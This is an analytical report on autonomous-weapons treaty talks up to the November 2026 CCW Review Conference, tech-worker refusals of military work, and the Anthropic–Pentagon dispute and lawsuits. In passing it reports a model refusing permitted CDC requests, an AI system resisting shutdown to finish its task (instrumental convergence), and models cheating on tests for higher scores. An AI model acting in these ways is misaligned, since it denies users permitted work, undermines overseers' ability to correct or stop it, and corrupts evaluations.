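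The definition also encourages people to ask whether a human or a machine made the decision, but at Minab that question did little to explain what went wrong. Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that no one checks the results afterwards. CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence* (2026) reported in July that military leaders had gone months without ordering the standard review of the intelligence behind the strike.

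## The treaty talks and what decided their outcome

While armies were buying targeting software, diplomats in Geneva were still deciding whether to write any rules for autonomous weapons. The talks began in May 2014 with an informal meeting of experts, followed by two more in 2015 and 2016. Delegates attended mostly to learn and did not have to agree on anything. In December 2016 the CCW's Fifth Review Conference set up a Group of Governmental Experts, a formal body open to every party to the treaty, which first met in November 2017. Rosert and Sauer point out that states kept asking this group only to discuss the weapons and report back.

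In November 2019, states adopted eleven guiding principles and asked the group to flesh out "aspects of the normative and operational framework", the first time they had requested a specific product from it. Sauer (2021), in *Stepping back from the brink*, records that Germany's foreign ministry described the principles as a "politically binding regulation", while the Campaign complained that diplomacy was moving at a snail's pace. The pandemic then delayed one of the two meetings planned for 2020 and forced states to shelve the other.

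The Sixth Review Conference, in December 2021, was the first serious chance to start negotiating a treaty. Dozens of states wanted to, but Russia opposed any new law and the United States preferred a voluntary code of conduct. The conference settled for ten more days of talks in 2022. Two weeks after invading Ukraine, Russia refused to accept the agenda for the first meeting, so delegates had to meet informally.

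In 2023 states tried again with a mandate that avoided the quarrel. According to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), they told the group to formulate by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The group's Dutch chair drafted a "rolling text" and revised it from session to session. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that this text was a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 agreed. The Campaign runs Automated Decision Research, so it has an interest in a high count, but the 42 countries put their position in writing.

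### The votes in New York

A majority can pass a resolution in the UN General Assembly, but resolutions are not binding. The Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, has voted on autonomous weapons every autumn since 2023.

| Year | For | Against | Abstained | What the resolution asked for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | A report from the Secretary-General on states' views |
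| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Informal consultations in New York |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Completion of the Geneva text, with a view to negotiations |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | A move to negotiating an instrument |

The full Assembly votes again each December, with slightly different totals. It passed the first resolution by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions, and the second by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions.

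The resolutions' requests became more demanding, but support for them hardly changed. The main shift was that the United States voted for the first two resolutions and against the next two. Russia voted against all four. In October 2026, Israel, North Korea and Belarus also voted against, and China abstained.

These votes are evidence against the idea that governments found the subject too silly to support, but voting yes committed them to little. A government can ask others to negotiate "an instrument" and still want that instrument to be voluntary. Far fewer governments wanted a binding one in Geneva.

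### The Review Conference of November 2026

The Seventh Review Conference opened on 16 November with two incompatible plans to consider. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), a Japanese news report based on the conference's documents, describes both. In a paper dated 4 November, the United States argued for a non-binding text, which states could apply without waiting for ratification and revise as technology changed. It said autonomous functions could reduce the danger to civilians and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. It wanted a first version by the end of 2029 and a report to the next review conference, in 2031.

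Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama replied on 13 November. They wanted 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol in time for that year's meeting of the parties. They said any remaining disagreements should be dealt with in the negotiations, not in another round of discussion.

Russia argued that existing humanitarian law is enough, and it backed this position with procedural obstacles. *You cannot hold a machine accountable* (Stanciuc, 2026), which draws on reports by NPR and Politico, describes Russia objecting to the agenda on the first day and keeping out observers, including the European Union. The other delegations carried on informally to get round its veto. As the Friday deadline passed, Russia repeatedly took the floor with objections and minor amendments, and Russian and American delegates huddled around the Swiss chair, Julien Thöni, according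 to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026).

Delegates reached a deal at about 4:30 on Saturday morning, 21 November. They instructed the expert group "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument on autonomous weapons (Guardian, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva*, 2026). Thöni told AFP that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" and everyone had settled on "elaborate" (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, The New Indian Express, 2026).

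According to 日本時事新聞, the final document keeps the 2023 wording about not prejudging the nature of the instrument. The group has to spell out how humanitarian law applies to these weapons and consider whether states need to codify that law or develop it further. It will meet for ten days in 2027, starting on 1 March, and ten days in 2028. It will then report to the 2028 meeting of the parties and recommend what legal form the text should take, but there is no deadline for a treaty.

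Bot Mutiny's headline described this outcome as a collapse of the talks, while The New Indian Express's described countries opening a path. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose country had chaired the conference, called it "a significant step forward" in a statement that appears in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The attempt to get a treaty mandate did collapse, but the process itself survived. The Swiss can also point to a real change since 2023, because the group must now write the instrument and not only list its elements, but this is a small step for three years' work.

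The decision requires the group's recommendation to cover whether states should adopt the text as a binding protocol, though it doesn't favour that option. Stanciuc, following Politico, wrote that the decision does not mention a legally binding instrument, which is wrong or at least too strong.

The final document records that the parties failed to adopt an agenda or rules of procedure and dropped the opening part of the final declaration, without naming any country or giving reasons. The evidence that Russia was to blame comes from diplomats and reporters who were there. Several news organisations gave similar accounts, so it is probably right. Opposition to binding rules was also wider than the headlines suggested. Reuters named the United States, Russia and Israel, while two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan and Turkey had resisted too. France wanted a "hybrid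 document" with some binding parts, and Germany avoided the word "protocol".

On the other side, the Campaign, which now calls itself Stop Killer Robots, published a count halfway through the week under the headline *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. JURIST describes the 98 more loosely, as states "supporting or open to" negotiating one. A government that is only open to negotiating may leave when it sees the draft, but a campaign that needs momentum has good reason to count it as a supporter.

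### How blinding lasers and landmines differed

In 2020, Rosert and Sauer compared the autonomous weapons talks with two campaigns that had succeeded. The table follows their comparison and updates the last column to 2026.

| | Blinding lasers | Anti-personnel landmines | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible injuries | Blindness, which people already feared, though there were few victims | Lost limbs, in photographs and hospital records | No characteristic wound |
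| Clear category | Yes, once states limited it to lasers designed to blind permanently | Yes | No, because engineers can add autonomy to almost any weapon |
| Military value | Useful, but armies could keep lasers for other purposes | Long undisputed, until studies found little effect on how wars ended | High: speed, fewer crew, no radio link to jam |
| Leading states | Sweden, Switzerland and France, later the United States | Canada and Belgium, among others | None in 2020; a group of seven by 2026 |
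| Voting rule | Consensus, inside the CCW | Two-thirds majority, outside the CCW | Consensus, inside the CCW |
| Result | Ban adopted in 1995 | Treaty signed in 1997 | Drafting continues until 2028 |

The ban on blinding lasers is the more instructive case because states made it in the same forum, under the same rule, and for a weapon that diplomats had once set aside as futuristic. Sweden and Switzerland began pushing for it in 1986. In 1989 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to avoid certain dangerous military activities, including the use of such lasers. The ICRC then held four expert meetings on how the weapons damage eyes and how losing their sight affects people's lives. It tried to persuade governments quietly, without shaming them.

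The United States at first opposed a ban on blinding lasers, then adopted its own policy of not using them and became a leading supporter of the ban. France and Germany wanted to prohibit blinding as a method of war, but negotiators in a closed meeting chose the American and British wording, which covered only weapons designed to cause permanent blindness and left out accidental injuries. Armies gave up fairly little, since they could go on using lasers to measure distances and guide bombs.

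Negotiations on landmines, by contrast, moved outside the CCW after its review conference in 1995 and 1996 only tightened the restrictions on mines. Canada invited states to negotiate a ban, and the talks took 14 months. Decisions could be made by a two-thirds vote, and only governments that endorsed the goal of a ban had full voting rights. Russia, China and India stayed away, while the United States took part and tried to weaken the text.

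Rosert and Sauer chose these two campaigns partly because both had succeeded, which limits what the comparison can prove. Even if every successful campaign had a clear category and a visible injury, some failed ones may have had them too. Rosert and Sauer acknowledge that their method cannot show which factors mattered most. The two cases are still useful for testing explanations, because each differs from the autonomous weapons talks in its own way.

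### Why there is no treaty

#### The interests of the major powers

The simplest explanation is that the countries best able to build the weapons don't want to give them up. Sauer, who thinks regulation is necessary and feasible, attributes much of the difficulty to the weapons' high perceived military value and to what he calls an "arms control winter", in which the big powers were abandoning old agreements and making no new ones. The voting is consistent with this, since Russia, Israel and the United States all oppose binding rules and have advanced arms industries.

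The laser case supports this explanation too, because those talks also ran by consensus and the ban went through after the United States changed sides. But other states made the landmine treaty even though Russia, China and India never took part and the American delegation tried to dilute it. The interests of major powers can therefore explain why those powers won't sign a treaty on autonomous weapons, but not, by themselves, why nearly a hundred other governments haven't written one without them.

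A power's interests are also not entirely fixed. The United States voted for the first two General Assembly resolutions but against a later one, though the military usefulness of drones had not changed so suddenly. However, it had opposed a binding treaty even when it was voting yes, so a friendlier administration might have changed the tone in Geneva more than the result.

#### The consensus rule

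If the 98 states on the Campaign's list were all parties to the CCW and were all sincere, they made up just over three-quarters of its 128 parties. Under the two-thirds rule that the landmine negotiators used, 86 votes would have been enough even with every party voting. The seven-state plan might have passed narrowly, but it would have failed if 13 of the 98 were only "open to" a treaty and changed their minds.

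The rule mattered a great deal in November 2026, affecting the content of the texts as well as the vote. In its paper to the conference, the ICRC complained that the expert group could not agree on what to prohibit or restrict and had fallen back on restating general principles of humanitarian law. The ICRC said a ban on weapons whose behaviour their users can't predict had wide support but was missing from the final version.

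The rule did not stop the laser ban, though, or the mine treaty, which states negotiated elsewhere. It decides the outcome only while a treaty's supporters choose to stay in the talks. It also gives them a veto, which they could have used against a weak mandate. Instead, Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria softened their positions in the final hours. "We cannot leave the table with empty hands," said Frederico Meyer, the Brazilian ambassador.

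#### The difficulty of defining the weapon

Sauer thinks the attempt to define autonomous weapons was a mistake from the start, because it copied older treaties in which negotiators described a piece of hardware and then counted or banned it. Nobody can tell how much a weapon depends on its operator by looking at it from outside, so he would have states define the human's role instead. Diplomats have often said that they can't regulate something they haven't defined, but Sauer doesn't believe the lack of a shared definition stalled the talks. He adds that some governments deliberately complained about the missing definition to justify delay.

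Events since then have mostly supported his view. On 4 September 2026 the expert group adopted a report with an agreed description of the weapons. Le Poidevin (2026) had reported that same day, in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, that diplomats were unsure the group would agree on anything. The description covers an integrated set of weapons and technical components that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by an operator. It excludes cases in which the person planning or carrying out the attack chooses the particular target and the moment of the strike. The Review Conference endorsed the report two and a half months later but still could not agree to negotiate.

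The agreement may be shallower than it looks. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) is subtitled "Consensus Without Agreement?", and a text that Russia and Austria can both accept probably leaves room for different interpretations. But the laser negotiators also disagreed over definitions, in their case whether to ban a weapon or a way of fighting, and they settled the dispute in one closed meeting once the main powers wanted a result.

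The definition does matter indirectly. Inspectors can't see autonomy in a weapon, so a government that gives it up can't easily check that its rival has done the same. That makes a treaty riskier to sign, particularly for a country facing an enemy it doesn't trust. A better definition would solve only part of this problem, because a rival could still cheat.

#### The campaigners' credibility

The remaining explanation is that campaigners damaged their own case, through the name "killer robots" or, as Solovyeva and Hynek argue, by blurring the line between expert and activist. If so, governments should have become harder to persuade as they heard more from the campaigners, but the opposite seems to have happened. By Rosert and Sauer's count, 30 parties to the CCW backed a treaty in 2020, mainly from the Global South, with Austria the only EU member. The Campaign's later count of 98 used looser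 criteria, but the increase is still large. None of the arguments in the American paper of 4 November relied on the view that the campaigners were unserious.

Blinding lasers are the other comparison. States banned them about twenty years after experts had set them aside as "future weapons". The label seems to delay a ban without preventing one, and by that standard the thirteen years since the Campaign's launch is not unusually long.

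The two earlier campaigns also suggest opposite lessons about how experts should behave. The ICRC's quiet meetings on lasers resemble the modest expert debate that Solovyeva and Hynek recommend. The landmine campaign also succeeded, but it had Princess Diana, photographs of children without legs, and published lists that shamed governments. Credibility could still have mattered to governments in the middle, such as Britain, Japan and Germany, which have the technology but no settled wish to use it without limits. Nobody has interviewed enough of their delegates to know.

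The first two of the four explanations account for most of the outcome, but only in combination. Under the consensus rule, opposition from Russia and the United States was enough to prevent a treaty mandate in the CCW. The explanation for the lack of a treaty outside the CCW lies with the states that want one.

### Whether to leave Geneva

In 2020, Rosert and Sauer advised against leaving the talks. Sauer is a member of ICRAC, which is part of the Campaign, so the criticism came from within the movement. The Campaign's leaders were by then publicly considering a separate process modelled on the landmine treaty, but Rosert and Sauer thought this was too early. They estimated that a new norm needs the backing of about a third of all states, some of them influential, before others follow, and the 30 then in support were well short of that. No "champion state" had taken on the role Canada had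 played in the landmine treaty, and governments in the Global South had not managed to form an alliance with Western ones.

They proposed changing the voting rule instead. They wrote that consensus is a CCW tradition that the convention does not strictly require, so the parties could in theory adopt majority voting.

Both halves of this advice look different after November 2026. A third of the UN's 193 members is about 65, and the Campaign counts 98. The group of seven that led the push for a protocol contains both Western and Latin American states, the alliance that was missing in 2020. The voting reform looks less practical, because the parties could not even adopt rules of procedure for the conference. A majority could presumably insist on a vote, but the states that object to binding rules would also object to a vote, and some would probably walk out. The talks would then lose the one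 advantage the CCW has over a separate process.

Campaigners have disagreed about whether to keep pursuing a treaty through the CCW. In September, Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) still asked the Review Conference for a mandate to negotiate there. By the last day of the conference, some groups were calling for a process outside it. Magnus Løvold, of the Lex International Fund, told Reuters that the draft deal looked designed to keep the talks "trapped in the dysfunctional consensus process". His complaint has some merit, since the deal gives the group 20 days of meetings over two years, fewer than the seven states had wanted for 2027 alone.

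States have taken stalled treaty talks to another forum before. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on a treaty regulating the arms trade, and its supporters took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it within days by 154 votes to 3. The ban on cluster munitions is a closer precedent. According to Rosert and Sauer, only 25 states supported a declaration against the weapons at the end of the CCW's Third Review Conference, and some campaigners feared that too few would accept Norway's invitation to negotiate in Oslo. Enough states accepted, and the resulting ban is now in force. However, those 25 states included several European middle powers, and the equivalent countries today, such as France and Germany, are hedging.

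The best argument for staying is that a treaty binds only the states that join it. 日本時事新聞 makes this argument for Japan. Russia and North Korea voted against the October resolution and China abstained, so a protocol without them would bind Japan but not these neighbours. Governments near Russia have reason to think the same way. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states began to withdraw from the landmine treaty, citing the threat from Russia, which had never joined.

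Supporters of the landmine model reply that the treaty changed behaviour well beyond its members. Rosert and Sauer report that it almost completely halted the trade in mines, and that even some countries that never signed largely comply. This was easier to achieve with mines because campaigners could show that armies would lose little by giving them up. Few generals in Ukraine or Russia would believe that about drones that keep flying when someone jams their signal.

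A treaty outside the CCW might therefore have to be as narrow as the laser ban, as well as independent like the mine treaty. The ICRC's proposals move towards that narrowness by prohibiting only weapons that target people and weapons whose effects users can't predict. They would restrict the rest, so that ships could keep their missile defences. Thöni expects the expert group to sort weapons in a similar way, into those that humanitarian law forbids and those that states can regulate. But the group also has to adopt its 2028 report by consensus, so any party could block the recommendation for a binding protocol.

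## Technology workers and companies that refused military work

While diplomats in Geneva waited for Russia and the United States to accept a treaty, a few engineers could limit military AI without winning a vote. Armies buy much of their software from commercial companies, and those companies depend on engineers who can refuse a project or leave. An engineer who is expensive to replace has leverage even if she can't convince a general that she understands the law of war.

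*Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) was an early attempt to explain when such refusals work. Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, interviewed some of the activists anonymously. Following labour economists, he defined bargaining power as the ability to harm the other side if no agreement is reached, while avoiding or withstanding harm to yourself. AI researchers had a lot of it because their skills were scarce. Estimates of the number of specialists ranged from about 22,000 to 300,000, and even people with little experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year.

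Workers also had more influence if their employer cared what the public thought. Belfield expected Google to be easier to embarrass than Palantir, which sells to a few large clients. Refusal is much weaker if somebody else can do the job. He also thought technology workers were at a disadvantage because few belonged to unions and many had signed agreements not to talk about their work.

In 2018, fifty researchers announced that they would boycott all collaboration with KAIST, a South Korean university, because they feared that one of its centres was developing autonomous weapons with the arms company Hanwha Systems. KAIST soon said that it would not work on such weapons. The threat was serious because a university depends on its standing with other researchers, but KAIST's promise may have changed little if it had no such plans.

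### Google and Project Maven

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. That September Google took on part of the work, supplying image-recognition software to pick out vehicles and other objects. The company did not announce the contract, which became public when Gizmodo reported it in March 2018. Google said the software flagged images for people to review and was for non-offensive uses only.

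In April more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel Project Maven and promise that the company would never build warfare technology. They wrote that even if Google did not fly the drones or launch the weapons itself, the military could easily use its software to help do both. About a dozen people resigned. ICRAC published a letter supporting the employees, even though Maven was not an autonomous weapon.

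In June the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired the following year. Days later Pichai published a set of AI principles that listed applications Google would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. He said Google would still work with the military in areas such as cybersecurity and training. The employees had changed the company's policy within three months.

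The signatories made up less than 5% of Google's staff, so their numbers alone don't explain their success. It helped that the contract was small. According to emails that reporters obtained, Google managers expected it to bring in about $15 million at first and eventually as much as $250 million a year. At the salaries Belfield cites, $15 million would pay 30 to 50 AI specialists for a year, so losing a few dozen of them could have cost Google more than the contract would initially bring in.

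In October Google also withdrew from bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit its new principles. This is better evidence of the protest's influence because far more money was at stake. But Google also said it lacked the certifications for parts of the job, and it might well have lost to Amazon anyway.

The Pentagon had other suppliers for Maven. By the end of 2019 Palantir had reportedly taken over Google's share. In 2024 the Army gave Palantir a $480 million contract for the Maven Smart System, which American forces used in 2026 to plan strikes on Iran. Nobody can know whether Google would have built something safer. Its withdrawal changed who did the work and may have slowed it, but Maven is far more important to the Pentagon now than it was in 2018.

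Google's own policy did not last either. In December 2022 it won a share of a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. In April 2024 it dismissed about 50 people after sit-ins against Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government. On 4 February 2025 it removed its list of applications it would not pursue, which included the weapons pledge. Explaining the change in a joint post, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a Google executive, wrote that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together on AI that supports national security. Hassabis had said in 2019 that the best thing AI researchers could do was "vote with their feet", a remark quoted at the start of Belfield's paper.

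### How Belfield's assessment has held up

Belfield wrote that the protests had "temporarily paused, and perhaps lastingly complicated" relations between the American military and technology companies. The pause did prove temporary. He named two things that could weaken the activists. Universities were training many more specialists, who might make existing ones easier to replace, and the newcomers might share fewer norms because they would not all have met at the same small conferences. He cited a small British survey in which 16 per cent of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought harmful, compared with 5 per cent of all technology workers. But the Georgetown survey published the same year found most American AI professionals positive or neutral about Pentagon work, so AI professionals may never have been as united as the Google letter made them seem.

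Microsoft had already shown in February 2019 that employees' scarce skills and a company's public brand were not enough by themselves to end military work. Some of its employees asked it to cancel a $480 million contract to supply the Army with augmented-reality headsets. The chief executive, Satya Nadella, kept the contract, saying Microsoft would not withhold technology from institutions that democracies had elected to protect their freedoms. Managers give way only if they believe enough people will leave, and Microsoft's managers evidently did not believe that.

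Belfield also described employees, company managers and the government as three players, each with a veto over the spread of military AI. This treats company managers as a single player, but the Pentagon needed only one capable company to agree. In July 2025 it signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. All four would have had to refuse a particular military use to keep AI out of it, and in 2026 one did.

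### Anthropic's two exceptions

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and started the company in 2021 because they feared that advanced AI could be catastrophic and wanted to develop it more safely. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Anthropic's lawyers told an appeals court in *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) that the company's guiding principle is that the most capable AI systems should also be the safest. A company founded because of fears about catastrophic AI risk thus entered the dispute over weapons as a military supplier rather than a campaigner.

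American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and Anthropic built special versions for them. Its terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Both prohibitions were in place when the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance, after 18 months of vetting, and later the $200 million agreement. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California sets out these facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

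The prohibitions were purely contractual. Once Claude was running on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic could not see users' requests, alter the model or switch it off, so the company had to trust the Pentagon to keep to the terms.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a new Pentagon platform. Officials told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered similar wording into every Pentagon contract for AI services. This wording would do little to restrict autonomous weapons, because no treaty or American statute bans them and the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive on them. Anthropic wanted its contract to set a limit that diplomats had failed to secure by treaty, though only for its own software.

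Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) gave different reasons for each. He thought surveillance law had not caught up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

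His objection to autonomous weapons was narrower. He wrote that they "may prove critical for our national defense", but that today's leading AI systems were not reliable enough to power them. He had offered to help the Pentagon make them more reliable, but it had not accepted. Like the similar argument Sharkey made in 2012, this one would no longer apply if the systems became reliable enough, so it would not satisfy campaigners who object on grounds of dignity.

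The Pentagon's complaint was about control. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders told him on 4 December 2025 that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Anthropic denied ever wanting a role in approving operations, and Judge Lin found no evidence that it had sought any restriction beyond its usage policy. Both sides may have been describing the same offer. Anthropic might have meant it as flexibility, while Michael imagined an officer phoning San Francisco during a missile attack. If Anthropic did tell him that officials would have to call for an exception, he was right to object.

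### The government's response

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called Anthropic's concerns understandable, and said that many other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to allow all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei pointed out that the first threat implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential.

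At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. He threatened criminal consequences if the company did not help. Hegseth then announced the designation in a post. He also barred every military contractor and supplier from any commercial activity with Anthropic, including business unrelated to defence. The war on Iran began the next day, when Claude was still part of the Maven system.

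Congress wrote the laws on supply chain risk with hostile foreign suppliers in mind, and its examples included Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus software, and the Chinese company Huawei. The Pentagon justified putting Anthropic, an American company, in that category with a four-page memo in which Michael warned that the company might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic received the formal notice on 4 March. That morning Michael had emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract, writing "I think we are very close here". By April, according to news reports, the National Security Agency had begun using Mythos, Anthropic's newest model.

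OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the government's break with Anthropic. This gave the Pentagon a substitute, though its six-month phase-out of Anthropic's technology suggests that it could not switch immediately. Amodei told his staff, in a message that soon leaked, that the safeguards in OpenAI's deal were "safety theater".

Employees of OpenAI and Google, writing in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the docket reproduced in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Trade associations, former judges, retired senior officers and Catholic theologians also filed briefs for the company. In 2018 Google's employees had threatened to withdraw their labour from their own employer. The employees in 2026 were asking a court to protect a competitor, which took some courage but did not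 by itself make it harder for OpenAI or Google to sell to the Pentagon.

Anthropic had most of the advantages that Belfield lists. Pentagon officials had called Claude "far and away the best" model, and the public knew its name. But Belfield's conditions describe workers bargaining with a company, which can at worst dismiss them. A government can cancel a supplier's contracts, scare away its other customers and designate it a threat to the nation. Anthropic says its designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

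### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, so the company had to sue in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Lin suspended one designation in March, along with the wider bans, but wrote in her order that the Pentagon did not have to use Claude and could move to other suppliers (Lin, 2026). In Washington, the appeals court refused in April to suspend the other designation. In their order, printed in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the judges traced the designation to a refusal by Anthropic. They weighed financial harm to one company against judicial interference in how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war.

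On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. By then the government had largely dropped its argument that Anthropic could reach into Claude after delivery, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other company's "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it did not trust Anthropic, because of the company's criticism and its hostility in the press. Lin held that punishing the company on these grounds was unlawful retaliation for its speech. Weinger (2026), in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, expected the government to appeal.

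On 25 September, the Washington court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Hegseth had raised the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing military operations to fail. The majority rejected the retaliation claim. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who had criticised Hegseth's decision at the May hearing, dissented.

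The majority's worry has some merit, even though Anthropic can't switch Claude off remotely. Developers train models to refuse some requests, and in 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, until Anthropic and its partners largely fixed the problem. A similar refusal during a battle could be serious. But the Pentagon tests each model before using it, and any supplier's model might behave unexpectedly. At the May hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Katsas himself stressed that the model was unpredictable, which is also Amodei's reason for keeping it out of autonomous weapons. Unpredictability is a better reason to be cautious about all such models than to exclude the one company that had warned about it.

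Lin's evidence on motive is harder to dismiss. Officials who truly feared sabotage by a company would hardly have kept its software in use for six months and continued negotiating with it. But the appeals court applied a different law and gave more weight to the executive's judgement in wartime.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. On 20 November Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed pro-government panels in three major cases since 2018. Anthropic remains shut out of Pentagon contracts, but Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban and Hegseth's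 order to contractors.

### Who should decide

The best objection to these refusals is that voters can remove a president who fights a war badly, but not the chief executive of an AI company. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* describes the institute's brief in support of the government, which argued that decisions about the conduct of war must stay with officials accountable to the president and the public. The brief added that a supplier able to withhold or limit a critical technology creates a risk even if it means no harm. People who applaud Anthropic might feel differently about a company that refused, just as sincerely, to let its software help defend an ally they care about.

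The practical objection to refusing is that another company does the work. Palantir took over Maven after Google left, and OpenAI signed an agreement when Anthropic refused. If the people who worry most about a weapon leave first, those who remain may worry less, and those who left lose the chance to influence its design.

These two objections conflict. If the Pentagon can easily find another supplier, a company's refusal to sell does not overrule the government. If there is no other supplier, the refusal does constrain elected officials, but the work does not go to anyone less careful. Anthropic's case fell in between, because the Pentagon had other suppliers but considered Claude the best.

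Anthropic answered the democratic objection by saying that the Pentagon could choose other contractors, and it offered to help with the handover. This is a good answer for a company that wants to leave, but it is less complete for one that wants to stay and keep its conditions, as Anthropic did, because officers would then have to plan around them. Still, governments routinely accept conditions from suppliers, and the Pentagon had accepted these. Congress, which is also part of the elected government, had never voted to allow or forbid autonomous weapons, so Hegseth was enforcing his own department's policy rather than a decision of the legislature.

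The practical objection, that a company can bind only itself and can later reverse its decision, is harder to answer. Google's pledge lasted less than seven years. Refusing can still delay a project, make it more expensive and warn the public about it, and the employees who objected to Maven at least did not have to build it. But a limit that covered every supplier, and that the next chief executive could not remove, would have to come from Congress or a treaty.

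## Ridicule and expert authority in the dispute over catastrophic AI risk

In February 2015 a reporter asked Andrew Ng about warnings that AI could wipe out humanity. Ng had built AI systems at Google and was then working for the Chinese search company Baidu. He said he didn't try to stop AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". People might settle Mars in a few hundred years, he said, and overcrowding there might then become a serious problem, but nobody could do anything useful about it yet.

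The interview appeared in Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, an article about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, rather than weapons. Journalists were therefore already using the Campaign's phrase for a different fear. A repost, Robohub's *The case against killer robots* (2015), dates the article to 27 February. The writer contrasted Ng, who built AI for a living, with Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, who did not. The joke worked partly because an expert made it.

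### From films to religion

Ng claimed that dangerous AI was far off, perhaps by hundreds or thousands of years, and that nobody could usefully prepare for it yet. As evidence, he cited machine translation programs, which had read practically every text that exists in both English and Chinese but still translated far worse than people who had read a fraction of that. He concluded that human-level AI would need very different algorithms.

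The forecast looks poor eleven years later. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years. The proof doesn't settle whether AI is dangerous, since a program that can do this might still be a harmless tool, but it makes a wait of several centuries hard to believe. Researchers also have something to work on now, since they can study models that cheat on tests to earn a higher score.

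Ng's remarks about evil software and sentience also addressed claims that most people who warned about AI hadn't made. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, written for a London think tank called the Sapience Project, replied that nearly all serious accounts reject the idea of a robot uprising, and that the danger comes from indifference, not malevolence. A system with almost any long task has a reason to resist being switched off, even if it hates nobody, because it couldn't then finish the task. AI safety researchers use the term "instrumental convergence" for the tendency of systems with very different aims to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as survival.

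Mary Wareham would have recognized Eden's complaints. Newspapers illustrated the subject with Arnold Schwarzenegger's cyborg face from *The Terminator*, and critics attacked film plots, sometimes attributing them to writers who had rejected those plots in print. An American think tank had called Musk and Hawking "fear-mongering luddites". Eden thought such attacks were unusual for a scientific controversy because the critics denied that there was anything to debate.

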